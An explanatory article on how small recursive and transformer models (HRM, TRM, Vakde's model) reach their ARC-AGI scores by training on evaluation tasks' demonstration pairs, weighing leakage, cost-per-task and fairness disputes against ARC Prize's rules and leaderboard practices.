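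The two findings are compatible because "solution" can mean either the answer to a question or the method for reaching it. ARC Prize meant the method, explaining in its post that training on a task's demonstration pairs encodes in the model's weights "a program that performs the task". For the toy task, the memorised method would be "reverse each row", stored partly in the embedding and partly in the network. The answer is the grid 0 0 4, 0 6 4, 6 0 4, which HRM would never have seen. Recalling the demonstration outputs would not help, because none of them is that grid and a partly correct grid scores nothing. The model still has to apply the method to a test input with two unfamiliar colours.

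"Memorising" is therefore a poor word for a process that includes working out the rule. HRM isn't given a rule such as "reverse each row". Training has to find an equivalent from three examples, and it can settle on a rule that fits all three but fails on the fourth grid. The word does fit in one respect, because HRM stores what it learns about a task under that task's identifier and cannot retrieve it for another task. ARC Prize based its claim on a run in which HRM trained only on the evaluation tasks and kept most of its score, and concluded that HRM is fundamentally similar to CompressARC.

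ARC Prize's other experiments also suggested that HRM's training mattered more than its architecture. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's, although HRM used more computation. The number of passes through the outer loop mattered much more, and going from one to eight doubled the score. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues' transformer baseline, which predicted each grid directly, had reached only 21%.

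### The Tiny Recursive Model

The case continued when a simpler model did better than HRM with the same data. In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. TRM replaces HRM's two modules with one network of two layers. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes in numerical form, updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats.

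TRM follows HRM's data protocol. It trains on the same 960 tasks for ARC-AGI-1 with up to 1,000 augmentations of each, gives every augmented version its own embedding, and chooses its answers by vote. A sentence in the appendix on training settings explains the embeddings. The main text gives the number of tasks and reports results on the public evaluation set, but readers have to infer that the model trained on demonstration pairs from that set.

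| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the network | 27,276,290 | 6,829,058 |
| Parameters in the embedding table | 448,720,384 | 448,719,872 |
| Size of table relative to network | 16 times | 66 times |
| Public score, ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Public score, ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

The parameter counts for ARC-AGI-1 come from Neri and colleagues, and the scores come from Jolicoeur-Martineau. The network shrank to a quarter of its former size, but the table barely changed because the table's size depends on the number of puzzles and augmentations.

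Counting the table affects one of the paper's headline comparisons. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that TRM beats most large language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. DeepSeek R1, one of the models in the comparison, has 671 billion parameters. TRM's network is about 0.001% of that size, and the network and table together are about 0.07%. TRM is tiny by either count, but it is below 0.01% only if the table is excluded.

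TRM doesn't need such a table in its other tests. Every Sudoku follows the same rules, so a single embedding works for all of them. After training on 1,000 Sudokus, TRM solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. The dispute therefore concerns only the ARC scores. In ARC the rule changes from task to task, and the model must somehow get information about each new rule.

The organisers did not hold the protocol against TRM. Chollet and colleagues gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper first place in the 2025 paper award, some months after ARC Prize had publicly described how models of this kind use the evaluation tasks.

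### What happens without the identifier

The most direct test of how much these models rely on their embeddings also used TRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification and ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks under three conditions. The conditions differed only in the identifier, with the same grids, network and vote over 1,000 augmented versions.

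| Identifier given to the model | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| The correct one for each puzzle | 40.00% |
| The same "blank" one for every puzzle | 0.00% |
| A random wrong one for each puzzle | 0.00% |

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM works like a "neural hash map", a lookup table in which the identifier is the key. The embedding would retrieve something like a program for the task, and the small network would run it. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the model's answers, not its internal workings. They also studied only one trained copy.

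The drop to zero is less damning than it looks, because any solver would show it under equivalent conditions. TRM gets its information about the rule through the identifier, so blanking the identifier is like giving a person a puzzle's test input without any of the examples. Using a wrong identifier is like giving them the examples from a different puzzle. A language model would also fail almost every task without the demonstration pairs in its prompt.

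The experiment also cannot settle whether the answers leaked. If TRM had stored the test outputs under each identifier, removing the identifiers would also have reduced its score to zero. The evidence against leakage has to come from the training code and tests on hidden puzzles.

Roye-Azar and colleagues argue that there was no leakage in the usual sense, but one of their reasons is wrong or at least badly put. They write that the identifiers of evaluation tasks do not overlap with those used in training. The training and evaluation sets do have different identifiers, but the evaluation tasks' identifiers must appear during training, attached to their demonstration pairs, or TRM could not have learned the embeddings its 40% score depends on. The better reason is that training did not use the test outputs.

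A second experiment in the same paper suggests that TRM reaches most of its correct answers in the first round of recursion. Roye-Azar and colleagues stopped the model after each round and scored the grid it had produced. It solved 38.25% of the tasks after one round, against 40.50% at the end. Wang and colleagues had found that extra computation at test time helped HRM a great deal on Sudoku but very little on ARC. They took this to mean that ARC puzzles need only a few transformations. Their finding also fits ARC Prize's account, in which training has already encoded a rule for the puzzle and the model mainly has to apply it to the test input.

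### How papers now describe the protocol

By 2026, several papers on recursive models openly described training on the evaluation tasks, which readers of the HRM paper had needed to work out from the code. The abstract of *How to Train Your HRM*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, explains that HRM needs test-time training on the evaluation tasks because each ARC task involves a new transformation. The paper divides training into three stages: first on the available training data, then on the evaluation tasks together, and finally on each task alone, which it calls "overfitting" in quotation marks.

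*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description, under the heading "Transductive protocol". The model trains on each demonstration pair as a separate example, including pairs from evaluation tasks, but never on the test input. It does not receive the pairs as context when it answers. The paper describes the task embedding as "the only channel connecting these demonstrations to the held-out test input".

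That description is in an appendix, and the main results table mixes protocols. It lists their model's 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 beside 36.25% for Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model they tested without fine-tuning. The main text mentions a "transductive training protocol", but only readers who know what that involves can tell that just one of the two models trained on the tasks.

The word "transductive" also fits only loosely. In its stricter sense, a transductive learner uses the unlabelled test cases during training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model trains on labelled examples from the same tasks, but not on the test inputs. The term fits better if the unit is the whole task, because the test tasks are known during training.

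Neri and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing the data in ordinary words. In their abstract, they say they evaluate "held-out queries from tasks whose demonstrations were available during training". They add that such a test measures whether a model can predict unseen outputs, not whether it generalises to entirely unseen tasks. They also distinguish access to the demonstrations from access to the answers, a distinction that many of HRM's first readers missed.

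Training on the evaluation tasks is standard among recursive models of this family, but a language model with fixed weights takes the same test without it. When *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) refers to "the standard ARC-AGI evaluation protocol used by HRM" and TRM, a reader who knows ARC mainly from language-model scores could easily assume that HRM and TRM weren't trained on the evaluation tasks either.

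## What was disputed when a small transformer trained on every puzzle at once?

Readers of the HRM paper had to work out for themselves that the model trained on the evaluation tasks. In December 2025, Mithil Vakde, an engineering physics graduate of IIT Bombay who posts as evilmathkid, openly announced a model that went further. It trained from random weights on the training and evaluation tasks together in a single run, and the first version also trained on the test inputs. That version solved 27.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks for about $2. A second version, in early 2026, solved 44% for 67 cents.

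The model's training cost drew as much attention as its method. In the first announcement, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde estimated that the model was 333 times cheaper to train than TRM, which Vakde said needs about three days on four high-end graphics processors. Researchers on X argued for and against the result. When the second version came out, Vakde published a list of their criticisms with a reply to each.

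### How the two versions work

Both versions are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but neither was trained on language. The model reads each input-output pair as a single sequence of symbols: a start marker, the input grid row by row, a separator, the output grid and an end marker. These three markers, the ten digits and an end-of-row marker make up the whole vocabulary of 14 symbols. To answer a puzzle, the model receives the test input and continues the sequence after the separator.

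Writing a grid as a sequence hides its two-dimensional shape, so Vakde gives every symbol three coordinates. Two locate a cell within its grid, and the third gives the layer. The input grid is on layer 1 and the output grid on layer 3, while the start marker, separator and end marker are on layers 0, 2 and 4. In the toy task, the 4 in the top-left corner of the test input is at (0, 0, 1), and the same corner of the output is at (0, 0, 3). Matching cells are always two layers apart, whereas with ordinary one-dimensional numbering the distance between them would depend on the size of the grids. When Vakde switched the second version to one-dimensional numbering, its score fell from 44% to 24%.

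Like HRM, the model answers from a task embedding instead of the demonstration pairs. It adds this vector to every symbol in the sequence. HRM and TRM have about 900 vectors per task, one for each augmented version. Vakde uses one vector for the whole task, partly because separate vectors might lead the model to memorise each transformation. The first version of the model had 28 million parameters in total, compared with about 456 million for TRM including its task vectors.

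A single vector doesn't give the model enough information on some puzzles. The toy task's rule changes when its grids turn by 90 degrees, and the first version had no label for the orientation. Voting could have compensated for this. If the model reversed the rows in all eight orientations, half of its predictions would be correct once turned back and the other half would show an up-down reflection. The solver can submit two grids, so it would still get credit. The second version has an extra vector for the orientation, which Vakde found helped only slightly.

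Removing the task embedding also lowered the second version's score to 24%, which is surprisingly high. Without the embedding or the demonstration pairs, the model presumably had to recognise many of the puzzles from the test input alone.

The first version chose each answer by voting across 800 variants of the test input, made from eight orientations and 100 recolourings. The second version needed far fewer. Vakde dislikes such augmentation and hopes to remove it, because it lets a person supply knowledge that the model should learn for itself.

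| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, ARC-AGI-1 | 27.5% | 44% |
| Cost of training and answering | about $1.80 | $0.67 |
| Layers in the network | 4 | 8 |
| Demonstration inputs | Learns to predict them | Reads them as context for the outputs |
| Demonstration outputs | Learns to predict them | Learns to predict them |
| Test inputs of evaluation tasks | Learns to predict them | Reads them only when answering |
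| Test outputs of evaluation tasks | Withheld | Withheld |

In the scheme of five access levels, the first version belongs at level 5 and the second at level 4, with HRM and TRM.

### The case for learning to predict the inputs

Vakde had set out the reasons for training on inputs before building the model, in *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*. The argument starts from the minimum description length principle, which CompressARC also uses. Suppose a puzzle has n pairs and each grid takes b bits to write out. Listing every grid takes 2nb bits. A solver that finds a program P for turning inputs into outputs can shorten this to

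nb + |P| bits,

where |P| is the length of the program. The term nb remains because the description still lists every input in full. Vakde's point is that the inputs have patterns of their own, so a program that generated both inputs and outputs would give a shorter description.

The same reasoning led Vakde to put all the puzzles into one training run. ARC puzzles share many ideas, such as symmetry and filling gaps, so describing them together should take fewer bits than describing each separately. On this view, a solver that ignores the test inputs or the other evaluation puzzles wastes information.

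Vakde's second reason came from spending three hours solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand. Vakde would form a rule from the demonstration pairs, then correct it after seeing the test input. Because this correction meant learning from the test input, Vakde concluded that a model would have to train on that input too.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. Vakde estimates that the length of the joint description grows only with the logarithm of n, but that would require a short program to generate the exact inputs, and ARC inputs are full of arbitrary detail. The toy task's demonstration pairs don't predict that the test input will have a 4 in one corner and a 6 in the middle, so the description has to include those details. A joint description can still be somewhat shorter, but by much less than Vakde's estimate implies. As for the corrected rule, a solver can learn from a test input without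 changing its weights. A language model reads the test input in its prompt and can revise the rule it has inferred there.

The experiments did not support the theory either. Vakde first credited input training with a dramatic improvement in cost and score, then added a note that this was too confident. In the second version, training on outputs alone gave 44% and training on inputs as well gave about 40%, which Vakde considers roughly equal. In a survey of earlier solvers, Vakde had noted that Akyürek and colleagues got worse results when they trained on the demonstration inputs, but blamed possible confounding factors. Vakde attributes most of the improvement between the two versions to more modern transformer components, more varied and better shuffled data, and twice as many layers.

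### Did the answers or the test inputs leak?

The bluntest criticism was that Vakde had trained on the test. Vakde replied that "training on the test" means training on the test outputs, which the model never saw. The usual definition is broader and would also cover the labelled demonstration pairs of evaluation tasks.

However, Vakde's argument that the model did not have the answers is convincing, and easier to check than the same claim about most solvers. The weights start out random, so they cannot contain answers from earlier training. The code is open, and a run costs less than a dollar. A sceptic can delete the test outputs from the public files, train the model, and restore them only to mark its predictions. Nobody can do this with a commercial language model, whose developers may have trained it on web pages that include the published answers.

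Critics also objected that training on test inputs leaks information. In many applications they would be right. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default and tests it on last year's applicants. If the model has already trained on those applicants' files, even without the outcomes, it has adapted to them in a way it can't adapt to future applicants. The model could then do better on the test than it will in use.

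An ARC test input is different because it always comes with the puzzle, and no solver can answer without reading it. Vakde is therefore right that training on a puzzle's own test input gives the solver no extra information. This argument doesn't apply to the test inputs of the other 399 puzzles in the public set, which a solver working on one puzzle at a time would not have. The objection here is to pooling the puzzles, and it applies equally to their demonstration pairs.

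Vakde stopped training on inputs in the second version, partly to show how well a transformer could do "with less controversy", but still considers the practice legitimate. In that version, only outputs count towards the loss. An evaluation task's test input has no output to train on, so Vakde removed the "test" field of the task files from the training data. The model scored similarly with and without input training, which suggests that it did not depend on the disputed practice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the test inputs, because Vakde also stopped counting the demonstration inputs towards the loss.

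### Is it fair to see every puzzle at once?

Vakde concedes more to the complaint that training on all the puzzles together is unrealistic, calling it "valid, but again nuanced". Critics argued that test-time training is traditionally done one task at a time. Akyürek and colleagues did work that way, but Li and colleagues had pooled the evaluation tasks in 2024, and HRM and TRM were later trained on pooled tasks too.

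Pooling is more realistic in some settings than in others. ARC Prize's competition gives a program all its hidden puzzles in one batch, so a program that learns from the whole batch is using what it was given. People do something similar when they read through an exam before starting and find that an easy question helps with a hard one. Outside a competition, problems usually arrive one by one. Like HRM, Vakde's trained model could not properly attempt a new puzzle without further training.

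Pooling also raises the score considerably. When Vakde trained on each task separately, the score fell from 44% to 20%. Comparing the 44% with the score of a language model that sees one puzzle at a time is therefore misleading unless the difference is explained. Vakde accepted this, removed the language models from the chart, leaving HRM, TRM and CompressARC, and added ablations with more comparable training. CompressARC is still not quite comparable, since it trains on a single puzzle. It is fairer to compare it with Vakde's separately trained version, which also scores 20%.

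Some critics went further and argued that the method broke ARC Prize's testing policy, whose wording Vakde considers ambiguous.

### What does it cost to solve one puzzle?

The first announcement placed the model on a chart of score against cost per task. Critics pointed out that this divides the cost of one training run among all the puzzles that share it. If training costs F, answering one puzzle costs v, and there are n puzzles, then

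cost per puzzle = F/n + v.

The README for the first version's code, *27.5% on ARC-AGI in just $2 using a 28M transformer*, lists costs of about $1.20 for training and $0.60 for answering. Across 400 puzzles, that is $0.0030 per puzzle for training and $0.0015 for answering, or less than half a cent in total. Someone with only one puzzle to solve would have to pay for a whole training run, which would cost somewhat less than $1.20 because there would be fewer puzzles to train on, but still far more than half a cent.

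Vakde replied that ARC Prize compares all solvers by cost per task, including TRM, which also trains on the puzzles together. Vakde also pointed out that the published costs of language models leave out pretraining, whereas Vakde counted both training and answering. Both points are fair, and because of the second, the chart favored the language models in one respect.

But a language model's developer pays for pretraining once, and the model can then attempt any puzzle. Vakde's training run prepares the model for only one batch, and a new batch needs a new run. Vakde conceded that the comparison was "apples to oranges" and now reports lifetime cost, the total for training the model and answering every puzzle. On that measure, the second version's 67 cents is clear and impressive, as long as the reader knows that it covers only those 400 puzzles.

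### How much can a public score show?

The first chart was also flawed because it compared Vakde's score on the public tasks with other solvers' scores on hidden ones. Vakde disclosed this in the announcement, called it "shady", and justified it by betting that the model would do even better on the private set. The bet was bold because ARC-AGI-1's private tasks had generally proved harder than its public ones.

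Readers also have to trust the developer's report of a public score. ARC Prize collects results from outside researchers on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where it labels scores on public sets as self-reported and warns that it can't verify them. Vakde's open code reduces this problem. For language models, Vakde argues that only scores on private sets should count, because the public answers are online.

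A model trained from scratch avoids that problem, but its developer can still fit the design to the public tasks by trial and error. Vakde's score on those tasks rose from 12% on 5 December 2025 to 27.5% on 18 December and 44% a few months later. Each time a developer keeps a change because it raised the score, a little information about the answers passes into the design. This happens even if the developer never looks at the test outputs, and the developer may not think of it as using the answers.

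The effect is probably modest here. Most of the changes were standard improvements that help transformers on many kinds of data, and nothing suggests that Vakde chose them to suit particular puzzles. A score in the forties is plausible for a model of this type, since N8python reports 47.75% in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* for another small transformer with test-time training on the same public tasks. But tuning may have raised that score too, and only hidden puzzles can show how much it contributed to either one. Vakde says the model does about as well as TRM on the private set.

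### The exam analogies

The argument resumed on Hacker News around the start of September 2026, and much of it involved comparisons with exams. TZubiri recalled university students who got ahead by collecting previous exams and solving the questions. Vakde, posting as evilmathkid, agreed that this would be cheating but said the model did the opposite, like a student who brings a textbook to the exam and learns the subject there. Vakde soon changed the comparison to a student who is born during the exam, receives a training set and the questions, and learns everything from scratch.

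TZubiri's comparison to students with old exam papers doesn't fit the model well. Those students have material that the examiner did not give them and that other candidates may lack, but the demonstration pairs are part of the ARC test and every candidate receives them. A closer comparison would be an exam with 400 questions, each preceded by about three worked examples that candidates can study without cheating. The old papers are more like the synthetic ARC puzzles that some developers use to train models in advance, which is why Vakde turned the analogy against language models.

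Vakde's comparison of the model to a student also has a problem. Even if the model was created during the test, Vakde designed it after running earlier versions on the same 400 public puzzles and seeing their scores. The comparison would fit a run on hidden puzzles much better, provided that the developer had not adjusted the program in response to earlier scores on those puzzles.

Vakde also appealed to the time limit. Students who practise on old papers spend more time than the exam allows. The competition gives a program 12 hours on four graphics processors, and the second version trains in an hour and a half on one consumer card. Vakde estimates that it would take only slightly longer on the competition's hardware, so all of the model's training could take place within the exam. But that is not a reason to count a score obtained by studying 400 questions together the same as one obtained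 by answering them one at a time.

TZubiri then objected that bringing a textbook to an ordinary exam would also be cheating. Vakde answered that an open-book exam would allow it, and pointed to established methods that keep their training data for use at test time. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, stores labelled examples and classifies a new case by finding the stored ones most like it. This is a good defence of bringing the training set, but TZubiri had no objection to that and was worried about training on the test set. In its usual form, k-nearest neighbours doesn't consult the other test cases, so the comparison doesn't support pooling the evaluation puzzles. Whether pooling is allowed depends on the rules of the test, as it does with textbooks.

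## What do the benchmark's own rules allow?

None of ARC's main official documents states outright whether a solver may update its weights on the demonstration pairs of evaluation tasks. Chollet's warning to developers, and the technical guide and testing policy that ARC Prize added later, contain some phrases that seem to condemn the practice and others that seem to permit it. Most of the answer comes from how the organisers run the test.

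### The official texts

Chollet created the original task repository in November 2019. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, holds a copy of its README from 2025. In it, Chollet reserves the evaluation tasks for testing a developer's final algorithm and warns, "do not leak information from the evaluation set into your algorithm". His two examples of leaking are looking at the evaluation tasks while building the algorithm and repeatedly changing the algorithm in response to its evaluation score. The copy includes edits from after 2019, so the warning may be more recent than the repository.

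Under the README's definition, a test-taker, whether a person or an AI system, solves a task by producing the right outputs "upon seeing the task for the first time".

ARC Prize repeats the warning almost word for word in its current guide to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and adds that the private tasks are private "to ensure models may not be trained on them". But in the same guide, it lists "active inference", an older name for test-time training, among the approaches developers can use, and credits it for the top solutions' performance.

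In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that it would count only scores on hidden tasks as verified. Two months later, in their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its tasks in advance.

In its testing policy, which it has updated since the start of September 2026, ARC Prize writes that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". Critics of test-time training are most likely to quote this phrase. ARC Prize also writes that it tries to give people and machines the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra "information, context, strategy, or answers".

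### Do the rules bind the model or the developer?

On a strict reading, these texts forbid a system from learning from evaluation tasks at all. The demonstration pairs are information from the evaluation set, and a neural network's weights are a large part of its algorithm, so training on the pairs leaks that information into the algorithm. The README introduces its two examples of leakage with "e.g.", so there may be other forms. If a machine can be a test-taker, the principle in the testing policy also seems to apply directly to HRM and Vakde's model, which have both trained on the tasks at length by the time they answer.

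The rules can instead be read as binding the human developer and forbidding preparation in advance. Both examples in the README describe what a person does while building a program. The reference to a "final algorithm" implies that the developer has finished it before testing, and a finished algorithm can include a procedure for training on whatever tasks it receives. In the testing policy, "what the test will be" concerns what the test-taker knows beforehand. The phrase comes from a passage on keeping the datasets secret, which ARC Prize says is essential for evaluating "whether a system is learning and adapting", so it would be strange for that passage to forbid learning.

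The strict reading would also disqualify every solver, because even one with fixed weights uses information from the evaluation set when it reads the demonstration pairs. A critic could reply that the information should be allowed in a model's prompt but not in its weights. That rule would be workable, but none of the documents contains it.

ARC Prize's conduct supports the developer reading. Its guide recommends fine-tuning on demonstration pairs, so the sentence about private tasks makes sense only if "trained" means trained before the test. The organisers gave top prizes to teams that fine-tuned this way and found no data leakage in HRM. In the 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues describe HRM, TRM and CompressARC as systems in which "all material task-specific training occurs at test time". They therefore count HRM's long training run as part of taking the test.

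The same passage shows how little attention the organisers have paid to joint training. It describes all three systems as networks that start from scratch "for a specific task". This is true of CompressARC, but HRM and TRM each train one network on hundreds of tasks.

The rules are most ambiguous about joint training, because they do not specify whether "the test" is one task or the whole evaluation set. Joint training is within the rules if the test is the whole set. But if it is one task, a solver that has trained on 399 others has extra information and context, which the testing policy is meant to rule out. The README's phrase about seeing a task for the first time doesn't help much. Training on a single task can reasonably count as one long first look, but this is harder to say of a model that returns to each task many times while training on the others. Vakde was right to call the policy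 ambiguous here, although the organisers accepted joint training when they verified HRM.

Tuning on the public evaluation set is a clearer breach of the README than training on demonstration pairs. Under both readings of the README, repeatedly changing a solver in response to evaluation scores is leakage, and this includes the tuning by Akyürek and colleagues and by Vakde. The same objection would apply to a solver that never updated its weights on an evaluation task.

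### How the competition enforces the rule

The competition runs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Each entry is a notebook, a file of code that can run from start to finish without help. According to ARC Prize's instructions for the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 track, Kaggle runs each notebook twice. The first run checks that the code works. The second, which starts when the developer enters the notebook in the competition, uses the hidden set.

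The notebook has no internet access, so it can't send the tasks to its developer or query a commercial model. The 12-hour limit applies to ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder gives a limit of nine hours on a single, larger processor.

Suppose the mirror-image toy task were in the hidden set. The developer would already have submitted the code, so they could not add a mirroring routine for this task. The program could still train on the task's demonstration pairs, alone or together with those of other tasks. It could not train on the answer, because the organisers never supply it. The procedure does not otherwise restrict how the program learns.

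Repeated entries are harder to control. Each score on a live leaderboard gives teams the kind of feedback the README warns about. Chollet and colleagues counted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest, or about ten per team. ARC Prize changed how it reported scores that year, partly to reduce data mining and overfitting. The live standings used the semi-private tasks, and the organisers scored the final entries only once on the private tasks, after the contest closed. Teams had to share their solutions before learning their final scores. A team could still tune its program to the semi-private set, but the gain would count towards a prize only if it carried over to the private set.

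### The two leaderboards

Outside the competition, ARC Prize maintains two leaderboards with different standards of evidence.

| | Competition | Verified Leaderboard | Community Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that determine the score | Semi-private for live standings, private for final results | Semi-private | Usually public |
| Who runs the solver | Kaggle | ARC Prize | The developer |
| Internet access | None | Allowed | Up to the developer |
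| Checking | Hidden tasks and published code | Hidden tasks, plus a code audit for outside submissions | Light review |

Most entries on the Verified Leaderboard are commercial models. ARC Prize normally requires providers to earn more than $10 million a month from their models, on the theory that a company with so many customers has to build models that work well outside a single benchmark. Providers must also agree not to keep the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize keeps web search off because a search could reveal the tasks.

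Developers of specialised solvers such as HRM can apply for verification too. They must publish the full solution, and ARC Prize audits the code before running it. Its staff then open the notebook, replace the public tasks with the semi-private ones and start the run. As in the competition, the developer finishes the program before it runs on the hidden tasks.

The policy sets no limit on the computing power or money that goes into pretraining, but it limits runtime costs to $10,000 and a submitted notebook's running time to 12 hours. A company may therefore spend any amount in advance on training a model with ARC-like puzzles. Test-time training on the hidden tasks can't start until the solver receives them, so all of it counts towards the runtime limits. These rules allow a lot of advance preparation, even though the benchmark's makers want preparation to be impossible. ARC Prize relies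 on the novelty of the tasks to prevent it, rather than on limits to what companies spend on preparation.

ARC Prize has not applied the runtime limits strictly. HRM took 12 hours and 35 minutes on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and ARC Prize accepted the result, noting that optional checkpoints had added about 50 minutes. The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000 for that model on the semi-private set.

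### How far public and hidden scores may differ

ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the solver does about as well on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones. It allows a different gap for each version of the benchmark because the sets differ in difficulty.

| Version | Largest accepted difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 percentage points | The public tasks are easier |
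| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 percentage points | The two sets are closely matched |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 percentage points | The public environments are harder |

If a developer trained an ARC-AGI-2 solver on the public answers and it scored 60% on the public tasks and 25% on the semi-private ones, the 35-point gap would rule out verification. But comparing the scores would not identify a solver that trains only on demonstration pairs, because it also trains on the semi-private tasks' pairs and may improve on both sets. HRM's nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 is within the current limit.

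The check is less useful at low scores. An ARC-AGI-2 solver that scored 4% on the public tasks and 1% on the semi-private ones would pass, even though its second score is only a quarter of its first.

ARC Prize also tracks how the gap changes over time. If it narrows across many solvers, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, giving models the same advantage on them as on the public tasks. A small gap for one new solver can still be reassuring. A narrowing gap would be hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-2, because the gap there should be close to zero even without a leak.

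ARC Prize investigates suspected violations, such as "targeting our evaluation sets". Its board then makes a recommendation with advice from an independent academic panel. Possible penalties include removing the result, publicly announcing that it was invalid, and banning the party from future tests, permanently if necessary. The policy does not define "targeting". When ARC Prize examined HRM, it called the evaluation tasks in the training data "the tasks being targeted during evaluation" and found nothing improper. The penalties are therefore probably not meant for training on demonstration pairs alone.

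### The 2026 ruling on test setups

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 led Chollet to explain more precisely what kind of preparation he objects to. The dispute concerned the harness, the software that presents each game to a model and passes back its moves. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had held back its GPT-5.6 Sol model. One of the two settings preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises older parts of a long session. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with both settings enabled, compared with 7.8% in the official harness.

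Chollet replied that the benchmark does not allow harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". It does allow general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users of the provider's API. He acknowledged that different settings might make comparisons between providers less even, but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported.

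Chollet was discussing how to test general-purpose commercial models, not setting a rule for every ARC solver. Such a rule would exclude most competition entries, as well as HRM, TRM and Vakde's model, whose developers designed their data formats and augmentations around ARC puzzles. ARC Prize also explicitly accepts some "bespoke solutions" for verification. Chollet objected to people building knowledge of the benchmark into a system beforehand, which fits the view that the rules are aimed mainly at developers. His objection gives no reason to forbid a model to learn from a task during the test.

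ARC Prize changed its reporting in September, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses the provider's own tools for managing context. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels, because the standard harness allows comparison between models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize has not introduced similar labels to separate ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 solvers with fixed weights from those that train on the evaluation tasks.

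The prize rules for ARC-AGI-2 also changed during 2026. In March, ARC Prize made the $425,000 first prize depend partly on "solution type", without explaining the term. It later dropped that condition, divided the money among more prizes and awarded a separate grand prize for the best written account of a solution. Neither version of the rules forbids test-time training. Faisal reports that the 2026 results ended the ARC-AGI-2 competition and that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

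## How much does this training add, and do the scores hold on hidden puzzles?

ARC Prize's rules leave open whether a solver may learn from one evaluation puzzle to answer another, so it matters how much solvers gain by doing this. A jointly trained model can learn about a puzzle from the training set, from the puzzle's own demonstration pairs and from the other evaluation puzzles. Nobody objects to the training set. The strictest critics object to both of the other sources, and their case is stronger against the other evaluation puzzles, which a solver working on one puzzle at a time would never see.

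ARC Prize and Vakde each retrained a model with some of this material removed. CompressARC, which trains on only one puzzle, serves as a comparison.

| Solver | What it trained on | Public score, ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Training set, ConceptARC and evaluation set together (960 tasks) | 41% |
| HRM | Evaluation set alone (400 tasks together) | 31% |
| Vakde's second version | Training and evaluation tasks together | 44% |
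| Vakde's second version | Each evaluation task separately | about 20% |
| CompressARC | Each evaluation task separately | 20 to 21% |

The 41% is ARC Prize's figure for HRM's claimed score, which Wang and colleagues give as 40.3%.

### A puzzle's own examples and everyone else's

ARC Prize got the 31% by training HRM again without the 400 training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks. The model solved about 40 fewer of the 400 puzzles, too large a drop to attribute to chance, but it kept three-quarters of its score. The 560 removed tasks therefore helped HRM but weren't essential. The experiment can't show why they helped, because removing them changed both the content and the amount of training data. HRM may have learned particular ideas from those tasks, or it may simply have benefited from having more than twice as many examples.

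ARC Prize correctly concluded that most of HRM's performance comes from training on the evaluation tasks. But HRM still trained on all 400 of them together, so one puzzle could help with another, and most of the performance may not come from each puzzle's own examples. ARC Prize pointed this out and described a stronger experiment, in which a separate copy of HRM would train on each task. It didn't have time to run the experiment, but speculated that the score would be close to CompressARC's 21%.

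If that guess is correct, HRM gets about half of its 41% from a puzzle's own examples, a quarter from the other evaluation puzzles and a quarter from the remaining 560 tasks. The split would still depend on which data is removed first. The training and evaluation sets share many ideas, so HRM might lose much less than 10 points if it were trained without the other evaluation puzzles but still with the training set.

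When Vakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell by 24 points. Vakde describes this run as "compressARC style", and CompressARC learns from one puzzle and nothing else, so each separate copy seems to have lost the training set as well as the other evaluation puzzles. Any solver is allowed to use the training set, and critics dispute only the use of the evaluation puzzles. The result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing each.

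The separate runs were also hard for the transformer. It had eight layers, random starting weights and about three examples, so it could easily learn a rule that fitted those examples but failed on the test input. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC for this situation, and it reaches the same score with a far smaller network. A transformer better suited to single puzzles might score above 20%.

The 20% figure is somewhat uncertain. An unfinished draft of Vakde's post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, gives 24% for separate training and 20% for the model without three-dimensional coordinates, but the published post reverses these numbers. A chart caption in the published post puts the model without the coordinates at about 25%, which supports the published version. With either figure, separate training roughly halves the score.

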